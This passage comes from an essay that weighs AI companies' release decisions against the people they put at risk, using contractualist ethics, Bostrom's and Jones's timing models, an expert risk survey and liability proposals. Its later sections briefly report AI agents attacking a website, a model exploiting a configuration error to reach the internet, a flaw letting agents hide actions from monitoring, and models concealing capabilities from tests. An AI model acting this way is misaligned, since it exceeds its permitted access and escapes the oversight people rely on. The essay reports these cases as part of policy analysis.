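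People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom accounts for this with a figure typical of health economics. Applied to fixed lifespans, that figure implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 103 years. Many people would surely refuse. Anyone who would refuse even if winning meant living another 1,400 years has a break-even risk below 50%.

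Some people go further and think a life is more or less complete at about seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, because he thinks the appeal of stopping at seventy comes from illness and loneliness in old age, which superintelligence might cure. He may be right, but someone who disagrees isn't obviously unreasonable, and the company has to justify the release to her too.

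### The dying adult and the healthy child

Averages can't show that a risk is in each person's interest. The table compares two kinds of success for an adult with one year to live and a healthy child who can expect another 70. In one, people get Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. In the other, AI cures diseases but people still age normally, and I assume the adult would live another 30 years and the child another 75.

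| If the AI works | Adult's break-even risk | Child's break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both live 1,400 years | 99.9% | 95% |
| Both live a normal lifespan | 97% | 7% |

Jones's formula gives a similar contrast, though he doesn't apply it to individuals. With gamma at 2, a healthy person whose life AI wouldn't lengthen should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If a cure would cut someone's yearly death rate from 100% to 1%, that person should accept a risk of up to 98%.

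A defence that appeals to each person's interest has to work for the person with the least to gain, in this case the child. If p is 1 in 100,000, it may well work even for her. Her expected loss is one hundred-thousandth of 70 years, or about six hours, and a useful medical advance could easily add more than that to her life on average. When the risk is that small, the company's claim that everybody gains isn't absurd.

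### Careful development as the alternative

Releasing the system early rather than later would add very little to those gains. If the company waits six months, the child gets the same cures six months later and at a lower risk. Defending early release by comparing it only with never releasing the system ignores the option of waiting, which the exposed people would probably choose.

The surgery comparison supports the same conclusion, since a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom calculates how long to wait if people have a yearly death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r. Waiting a little longer increases life expectancy while the remaining risk is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table applies this formula to a system whose risk of killing everyone starts at 20%.

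| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The model recommends the longest waits when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work isn't worth waiting for and very fast work is soon finished. But these waits are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. Most people's risk of dying is low now and much higher later, so a short delay leads to fewer deaths than the model implies. If safety work removes 10% of the risk from launching each year, then with the lower death rate an immediate launch makes sense only if that risk is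 below about 6%, rather than 19%.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to pause for some months or a few years once a system is ready. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after that point, because researchers can study the real system. If tests can show how risky the system is, the best deployment date depends on the results. Bostrom doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He tentatively suggests developing the system quickly and being prepared to slow down before full deployment. The investors object to a pause at roughly that stage.

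Jones's original models leave out safety work, though he says delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Another alternative is to spend more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the usual value of a life implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. In a draft of the paper, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its income in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

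The same reasoning suggests a better option in the running example. Delay costs the investors $2 billion, and 100 million people are exposed to the risk. If each exposed person paid the investors $20 to delay, the investors would lose nothing, and each exposed person would avoid a risk worth $142. Everybody would have better prospects than under an early release. The strongest complaint against this option would come from exposed people who would rather have the delay for free, and it would amount to $20 each. So the ex ante rule, which supported early release when the only alternative was an uncompensated delay, now supports waiting.

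This would be an odd arrangement, because people shouldn't normally have to pay a company not to endanger them, and other companies might invent dangerous plans to collect payment. But the arrangement shows that the early release isn't in everyone's interest, even counting the investors.

### Those who would die waiting

Delay isn't better for everyone once we count medical benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, or 1 in 47,000 of the world's population. If a release would end disease and ageing, an average person should accept an added 1 in 100,000 risk of death to get it about half a day sooner.

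But hardly anyone is average. Suppose that success would give each person 1,400 years and that the company is considering a six-month delay.

| Person | Chance of dying during the delay | When the delay improves her prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.035% | If it reduces the risk at all |
| Average person | 0.39% | If it removes more than about 0.35 percentage points of risk |
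| Adult with a year to live | 39% | Only if the risk starts above 39% |

The 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting because she already has the low death rate that superintelligence would give everyone else. The dying adult could lose his life, and he has a real complaint against delay. His position is closer to that of a drowning man whose rescuers check their equipment first than to that of someone who misses a bonus.

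On the ex ante view, this complaint could decide the matter. The child in the earlier example loses six hours of expected life at a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the adult would gain 29 years from a cure, his complaint is stronger than hers as long as the early release has a better than 1 in 41,000 chance of saving him when a later one wouldn't. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the child loses about 26 days, and the chance of saving him must be better than 1 in 414 for his complaint to be stronger.

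Even a 1 in 41,000 chance may be more than the company can offer. A new drug usually takes years to get through trials and reach patients, so releasing a general AI system in March rather than September will seldom save a man with one year to live. The company might also be able to help him without exposing everyone else, by giving medical researchers controlled access to the system while the safety work continues. If it could do that and doesn't, it can't use his illness to justify a general release.

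Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor tend to gain most from an early launch, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want to move faster. But it isn't clear who is worst off. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and he thinks their claims are equally strong. That seems right, because their lives would be equally long either way. The same reasoning suggests that a child who dies in a catastrophe at 8 has fared much worse than a man who dies of an illness at 76.

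### Making sure that nobody expects to lose

Morgan-Knapp's rule is that regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose by it. The rule is easier to satisfy than it first looks, because regulators can change who expects to lose. They first identify the people with the most to lose and the least to gain, partly through public hearings, and then improve these people's prospects until they have no reason to object.

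One way is to require stricter safety standards. Morgan-Knapp's example is the casing of a gas well, which is less likely to leak if the company spends more on it. A cost-benefit analyst stops adding protection when the extra cost exceeds the total benefit. Morgan-Knapp considers only the neighbour's own gains and losses. What the company's investors save on a cheaper casing doesn't count, because she gets none of it. For AI, this would mean more months of testing than a cost-benefit analyst would recommend.

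Another option is to give the people exposed to the risk some of the benefits. No safety standard can stop every aircraft from falling, but a tax on air travel could pay for schools or medical care for the Amish, who are exposed to that risk even though they don't fly. In the running example, the company would have to give each of 100 million exposed people at least $142, a total of $14.2 billion. It couldn't afford this if 100,000 investors gained $2 billion between them, but if a million investors gained $20 billion, it could pay everyone and have $5.8 billion left. Actually making the payments would answer the objection that the public bears the risk while the investors take the money.

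The dying adult fits this scheme less well. Under Morgan-Knapp's rule he has no veto over delay, just like the investors. This is a serious limitation of the rule if the activity is the only thing that could save him.

### Paying victims afterwards

Companies can also improve people's prospects by promising to pay anyone they harm. Morgan-Knapp prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes even if it wasn't careless. Since a company may go bankrupt before paying, regulators could make it buy bonds covering the worst case. The regulators would pay victims out of the money and return the rest to the bondholders.

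Endörfer's callousness objection applies even to this generous promise. Suppose that under one rule, anyone injured by falling debris, like the Amish farmer, receives $500,000. Under a second rule, everyone below the flight path receives 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. If each person's risk of injury is one in a million, both rules are worth 50 cents to them beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were $1, an ex ante contractualist would have to prefer the second.

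Endörfer considers several replies. People might be afraid of going uncompensated, or averse to risk, but a slightly larger advance payment would make up for either. Another reply is that there might be a separate duty to help injured people. If that duty is limited to emergency care, the farmer is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires as much as the $500,000, the victim no longer has a large complaint, so ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage over theirs.

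This last point is weaker for deaths than for injuries, because no payment can compensate someone for dying. An ex ante contractualist could therefore accept a generous duty to help the injured and still be more permissive than an ex post contractualist about activities that sometimes kill. That permissiveness may or may not be an advantage in the case of AI.

After human extinction, nobody could pay or receive compensation. A bond to cover even the deaths of 100 million people, at $14.2 million each, would cost $1.42 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's yearly output. Morgan-Knapp concedes in a note that later payments can't improve the prospects of people whose only risk is instant death, and that they may need to be paid in advance. Endörfer finds that kind of compensation callous, but it is the only kind left. An ex post contractualist also loses the easiest way to permit the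 release, since nobody could reduce the victims' complaints afterwards. Compensation can do more in a smaller catastrophe, where many of the injured and bereaved would survive.

### Asking people

Even if the release gave every exposed person the best available prospects, none of them would actually have agreed to it. Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, so it yields only hypothetical consent. Surgery normally requires actual consent, and a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who has refused, however good the odds are. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. He thinks people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out these preferences.

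Bostrom replies that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He adds that concern for other people may roughly balance out, since old people care about grandchildren who would benefit from waiting and young people care about grandparents who wouldn't.

People don't always want what is best for them according to the calculations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58, an age at which he stands to gain more than most from Bostrom's 1,400 years. He still finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. He may doubt the numbers or care about more than his own prospects, but in either case the company can't claim that he has consented.

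There is also evidence that people are poor judges of what others would accept. Bostrom cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people value living longer, but it is also a good reason to ask people about AI risk before deciding what is in their interest.

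We would have to interpret the answers carefully, because someone who says she'd accept a 1% risk of extinction for a cure for cancer may not accept that risk if waiting a year for the cure would reduce it to 0.1%. Even if most people accepted the risk, they couldn't consent for those who didn't.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would be unworkable, though, because one refusal among eight billion people could stop the release. It would also be hard to explain why only the release needs consent, since the dying adult never agreed to wait. A public decision in which both he and the child's parents have a say is probably the closest practical substitute. It wouldn't show that each person consented, but the company wouldn't have decided for all of them.

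### Living at someone else's discretion

People can object to a company's power over them even when they expect to benefit from how it uses that power. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss residents of Chandler, Arizona, who slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a Google company was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

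Maheshwari and Nyholm explain this complaint with the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes, but who depends entirely on the master's goodwill. Similarly, the testing companies had moved to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and nothing required them or the state to consult the residents. The power to impose a risk is dominating to the extent that those exposed can't control it, avoid it without great hardship or hold anyone to account for it.

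On this view, domination can make a risk wrong whatever its benefits. This directly challenges the company's defence, because someone with the best available prospects could still reasonably object that the choice wasn't the company's to make. Scanlon's theory allows such an objection, since under it people can object to how a principle treats them as well as to the burdens it places on them.

The strength of the objection is less clear. Suppose the release would almost certainly save the dying adult, and the only complaint is that nobody consulted the neighbours. Few people would let him die for that reason. The objection also applies to delay. If the company alone decides whether to hold back a life-saving system, the adult is at its mercy, just as the child is when the company alone decides to release.

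So the complaint about domination is a reason to give the exposed people some control over the decision, not a reason to prefer either date. They would have that control through rules the company can't change and officials or outside experts who can overrule it. With most risks, the threat of lawsuits and prosecution provides part of that control. But nobody could sue or prosecute a company after human extinction, so any check on its power has to work before the release.

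## What follows for AI companies' decisions

So far p has been an invented number or a fraction of Amodei's guess. Anyone who must review a release beforehand needs a better estimate. A recent survey of expert opinion on AI catastrophe gives alarming figures, but none can simply replace p.

### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next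 five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new AI safeguards, and again assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Without new safeguards, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With safeguards, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power, were each at 11%.

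If p were 12%, the exposed person's complaint would outweigh almost any investor's. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a catastrophe might kill nobody. The 12% also covers what everyone does with AI over five years, not what one company adds by releasing one system. The table shows how much these differences matter, assuming that victims are drawn at random from the world's population and that 100 releases contribute equally to the risk.

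| What the catastrophe does | Each person's risk of death over five years | One release's share | Value at $14.2 million per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroys $100 billion, kills nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Kills 1 million people | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | $2.13 |
| Kills 800 million people | 1 in 83 | 1 in 8,300 | $1,700 |
| Kills everyone | 1 in 8 | 1 in 830 | $17,000 |

The same 12% could therefore give an exposed person no complaint or one worth $17,000. A delay would remove only part of one release's share. We also can't add the five figures, because the risks overlap and the experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

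The difference between the two scenarios is more useful, because contractualists compare a risk with the alternatives. The experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, so they thought affordable precautions could remove nearly half the risk. They may have had different precautions in mind, and most of these would require many companies and governments to act. Still, a company that claims nothing useful could be done would have to explain why these experts are wrong.

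The experts may also be too pessimistic. Some nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long survey about its risks. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much deadlier catastrophes, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case. The stricter definition explains an unknown share of the gap.

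### Whose estimate should count

Averaging two risk estimates doesn't settle a disagreement about whether to release, because the result can depend on which average is used. Suppose a company puts p at 1 in 100,000 and an outside expert puts it at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000. The geometric average, which treats being ten times too high as no worse than being ten times too low, is 1 in 10,000. For an investor whose complaint is worth $5,000, the break-even risk is 1 in 2,840, so ex ante contractualism favours waiting if the ordinary average is used and releasing if the geometric average is used.

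The company knows its system best but earns more if the estimate of the risk is low. Members of the public bear the risk, but that gives them no special insight into its size. An exposed person could reasonably reject a principle that lets the company rely on its own estimate, and an investor could reasonably reject one that always adopts the highest estimate anyone proposes. Both have much less reason to reject a principle that relies on independent experts who can examine the system.

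Access to a company's internal systems matters when outsiders assess its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They could hardly have found these weaknesses from OpenAI's public statements alone. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

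The public also needs to know what the company knows about the risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The people exposed have at least as good a claim to this information as investors, who can read the warnings and decide not to buy.

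When even independent experts can't agree on the risk, the precautionary principle offers some guidance. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible results. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI for this reason. Their argument concerns governments, and the principle doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. But it suggests that if nobody can tell whether p is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the company shouldn't be free to assume the lower figure.

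### Häggström on tolerable risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. He describes a taxi driver who sees a bridge opening ahead and asks his passengers whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. The AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But it might endanger eight billion people instead of four, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people who might be killed.

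Häggström wouldn't object to a 10⁻³⁰ probability of global catastrophe, which is smaller than the chance of starting one by crossing the street. At one in a million, he gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but doesn't think they settle whether the risk is acceptable, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own parameter, but says it is well below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

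A contractualist would also object that the Faust parameter differs from person to person. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but that doesn't justify imposing it on someone who would accept only 0.1%. Häggström's answer is collective consent. Since giving each person a veto would be unworkable, he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

### Three principles a company might offer

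A company that wants to justify its releases to an exposed person might defend one of these principles:

- A company may release a system whenever the expected benefit to society is positive.
- A company may release a system whenever the risk is below a fixed level and it has taken reasonable precautions.
- A company may release a system whenever a rival would otherwise release something at least as dangerous.

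### When society gains on balance

Contractualists can object to the principle of positive social benefit because it adds up gains and losses across people. The principle is also too weak for people who accept aggregation, because it requires only that releasing a system now be better than never releasing it. Suppose a release would bring $30 billion in benefits and impose risks worth $14.2 billion. The principle permits the release because its net benefit is $15.8 billion. But if a delay would cost $2 billion and remove nine-tenths of the risk, waiting would raise the net benefit to about $26.6 billion.

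The result also depends on whose benefits count. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ possible future people. If they all count, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means ten billion expected deaths, and the principle would forbid releases that it permits when only people alive today count. Counting future AI systems could have the opposite effect. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create enormous numbers of blissful AIs. It cites no company that has released a system for this reason. Many utilitarians would reject the gamble, but a principle that refers only to total benefit couldn't rule it out.

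An exposed person could reasonably reject being endangered for the sake of beings who will exist only if the gamble succeeds, and who have no complaint if nobody takes it. The principle is much easier to defend when the exposed people themselves benefit, but then the release is justified by their own prospects rather than by the total benefit.

### When the risk is below a fixed level

With a fixed limit, the company can assure the exposed person that nobody may put her at more than a certain risk, however much money is at stake. A limit that rises with investors' potential losses, as an ex ante contractualist might argue it should, offers her little assurance, and assurance is one of the things people want from a principle.

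The limit has to cover the total risk from all companies. Otherwise, each company could stay below it while together they expose a person to a large risk. Suppose a regulator allows the industry to add a 1 in 10,000 risk each year and expects 50 releases. Each release could then add about 1 in 500,000. Someone would have to divide up this allowance, and companies might rush to use it before their rivals did. These problems are awkward, but regulators already face similar ones when they cap total pollution.

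Showing that a system meets the limit is harder. A company would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000 per use. This calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, and a widely used system may have billions of uses. Häggström adds that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that testers have to run a model before they know whether it's safe to run. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

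Nobody can currently show by testing alone that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. A company could still argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that other safeguards would contain the system. If it can't make either argument convincingly, it hasn't met the conditions of its own principle.

The requirement to take reasonable precautions applies even to risks below the limit. If a week of testing would halve an already acceptable risk, the exposed person can still ask why the company didn't do it. People can dispute what counts as reasonable, as Fried's stadium example showed, but quick and effective tests are an easy case. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, so the experts' estimates suggest that the industry as a whole is above any plausible limit. But we can't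 tell from them which company, if any, has used more than its share.

The exposed person has less reason to reject this principle than either of the other two, provided that the limit covers the combined risk and someone other than the company decides whether a system meets it. An investor would sometimes lose a large return because a system narrowly failed to meet the limit, but she could account for that possibility before investing.

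### When a rival would release anyway

A company that defends its own risk-taking by pointing to its rivals may be right about what they will do. Anthropic warned investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own approach couldn't fully mitigate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If the public will face the danger whatever Anthropic does, it can seem pointless for Anthropic's investors to give up their returns.

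The argument that a rival "would do it anyway" fails to distinguish the risk a company adds from the risk it takes part in. Suppose two companies' systems each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. If both release, the total risk is about 1 in 500. Each company has added almost the full 1 in 1,000, even though its rival's system is just as dangerous. The rival's willingness to release reduces the risk a company adds only if one release replaces the other, for example because the rival gives up, or if the danger comes entirely from whoever releases first.

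A company whose release adds no risk still takes part in creating the danger. Suppose the public faces a 1 in 1,000 risk once any of ten companies releases a system, and no further risk when the others follow. If each company expects the others to release, each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference. All ten then release, and the public faces the risk even though no company says it added to it. If all ten had waited, there would have been no risk, and none could have cited a rival's release as an excuse.

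The principle permits both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. An exposed person would be better off under a principle that required all the companies to wait, so she has a strong reason to reject this one. Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain why companies race, but denies that it excuses them. He compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does worse because each person does what is individually best.

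Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how the reasoning works when two players compete for a prize worth V. A player pays I to deploy first, the system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both lose D. If the second player gets a share S of the prize, the expected results are:

- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

When we subtract the second line from the first, the catastrophe term cancels out, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. The size of D therefore doesn't affect whether a player would rather go first or second. Suppose the winner takes everything, I is $10 billion, D is $1 trillion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. A player would then rather go first whenever the prize is worth more than about $11 billion, but should expect to lose by going first unless it is worth more than about $122 billion. Tan calls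 the values in between the "suicide region".

D cancels only because Tan assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely whichever player goes first, and that the only alternative to going first is coming second. If holding back made the rival more likely to hold back too, D would no longer cancel. The model can't show that a company has to race, because Tan assumes that the rival will release. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

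A company may also argue that it is more careful than its rivals. In Tan's model, a player who thinks its own system is 95% safe and its rival's is 90% safe gains an extra $50 billion from going first, because it thinks this makes a catastrophe less likely. Such a player has more reason to race the more it fears catastrophe. But both players can believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

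Still, an exposed person shouldn't reject every argument that points to a rival. If a rival really will release a system with a 1 in 1,000 risk, and the company can replace it with one whose risk is 1 in 2,000, she is safer if the company does so. She might accept a principle that requires much more than a rival that is "at least as dangerous". Under this principle, a company may release a system only if independent experts agree that the release will lower the total risk, and the company has credibly offered to stop when its rivals do.

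Investors could also help to end the race. If Tan's two players split the prize equally, S is one half and neither gains by going first. A saver who owns the same share of both companies is in roughly this position, since she gets the same return whichever one wins. She has little reason to want either company to hurry, though managers and employees whose wealth is tied to one company still have reason to want theirs to.

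### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the argument from rivals, and a person exposed to the risk could ask whether continuing would lower the total risk or only keep Anthropic from falling behind. But the policy concerns what Anthropic might do, so we can't tell from the change alone how much risk it has added.

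Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing to mean that the other measures would have to apply across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic plans to rely on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

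The evaluators could help decide whose estimate should count, provided they have full access and can publish what they find. The essay also goes some way towards offering to stop if others do. That offer would be more credible if Anthropic said in advance what it would stop doing, which rivals would have to join and how anyone would check.

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times.

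This is some evidence that a short pause can produce useful information as well as postpone a danger. The pauses also show that a company can endanger people before it releases anything, so a principle that covers only release dates would miss part of the risk.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore gave up at least some expected sales because of a specific fault. If the fault could have led to serious harm, investors have a weak complaint against the decision, since they would be asking the company to sell a system that had failed the company's own tests.

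We don't know what any of these decisions cost investors. Both companies were still private at the time, so they had no public share price to show how the market reacted. We can't attribute the whole $150 billion cut in OpenAI's target valuation to the pauses. Anthropic's revision presumably spared its investors a possible loss.

Early release can cost investors money too. Anthropic told investors that it might discover a model's capabilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Suppose delay would cost an investor $20,000, but early release has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a withdrawal that costs her $100,000. Delay spares her that expected loss of $5,000, so her net expected loss from delay is $15,000, and the break-even risk falls from 1 in 710 to about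 1 in 950.

To apply the test to any of these decisions, we would also need to know how much risk the company added or removed. Without that figure, we can't conclude from OpenAI's pauses that it was careful enough, or from Anthropic's revision that it was too careless.

### Liability for harm that nobody can pay for

If companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would have a financial reason to be careful even when their estimates were private. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that ordinary negligence law doesn't give them enough reason, because victims have to prove that a developer neglected some established precaution. A court would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to deploy a poorly understood system at all. Weil therefore supports strict liability, which already applies to blasting rock with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

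The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law of this kind. It would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing catastrophic harm. Developers would be liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. The law's death threshold is 10,000 times lower than the expert survey's, so it would apply to many disasters that a large company could pay for.

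Liability works less well as disasters get bigger, because investors can lose only what they invested. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, more than nine times what Anthropic was worth at its offering price. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, its investors lose nothing more if twice as many people die.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the larger risk it took. This works only if near misses are common enough. If courts can collect at most $100 billion from a company each time, the company would take full account of a disaster that kills a million people only if there were at least 142 near misses for every such disaster. For human extinction, there would have to be more than a million near misses.

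Tan would require a company to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. A court could enforce this rule before a catastrophe. In Tan's two-player model, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which is impossible when the catastrophe is global. A smaller deposit would still make a company less eager to go first. With the figures used above, a $200 billion deposit would raise the smallest prize for which a player would prefer to go first from about $11 billion to $33 billion.

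A company that expected an enormous gain might give up the deposit. A fine it is willing to pay would not protect the people it puts at risk, so when a risk falls on everyone, regulators would need the power to stop an uncertified release as well as to fine the company for it.
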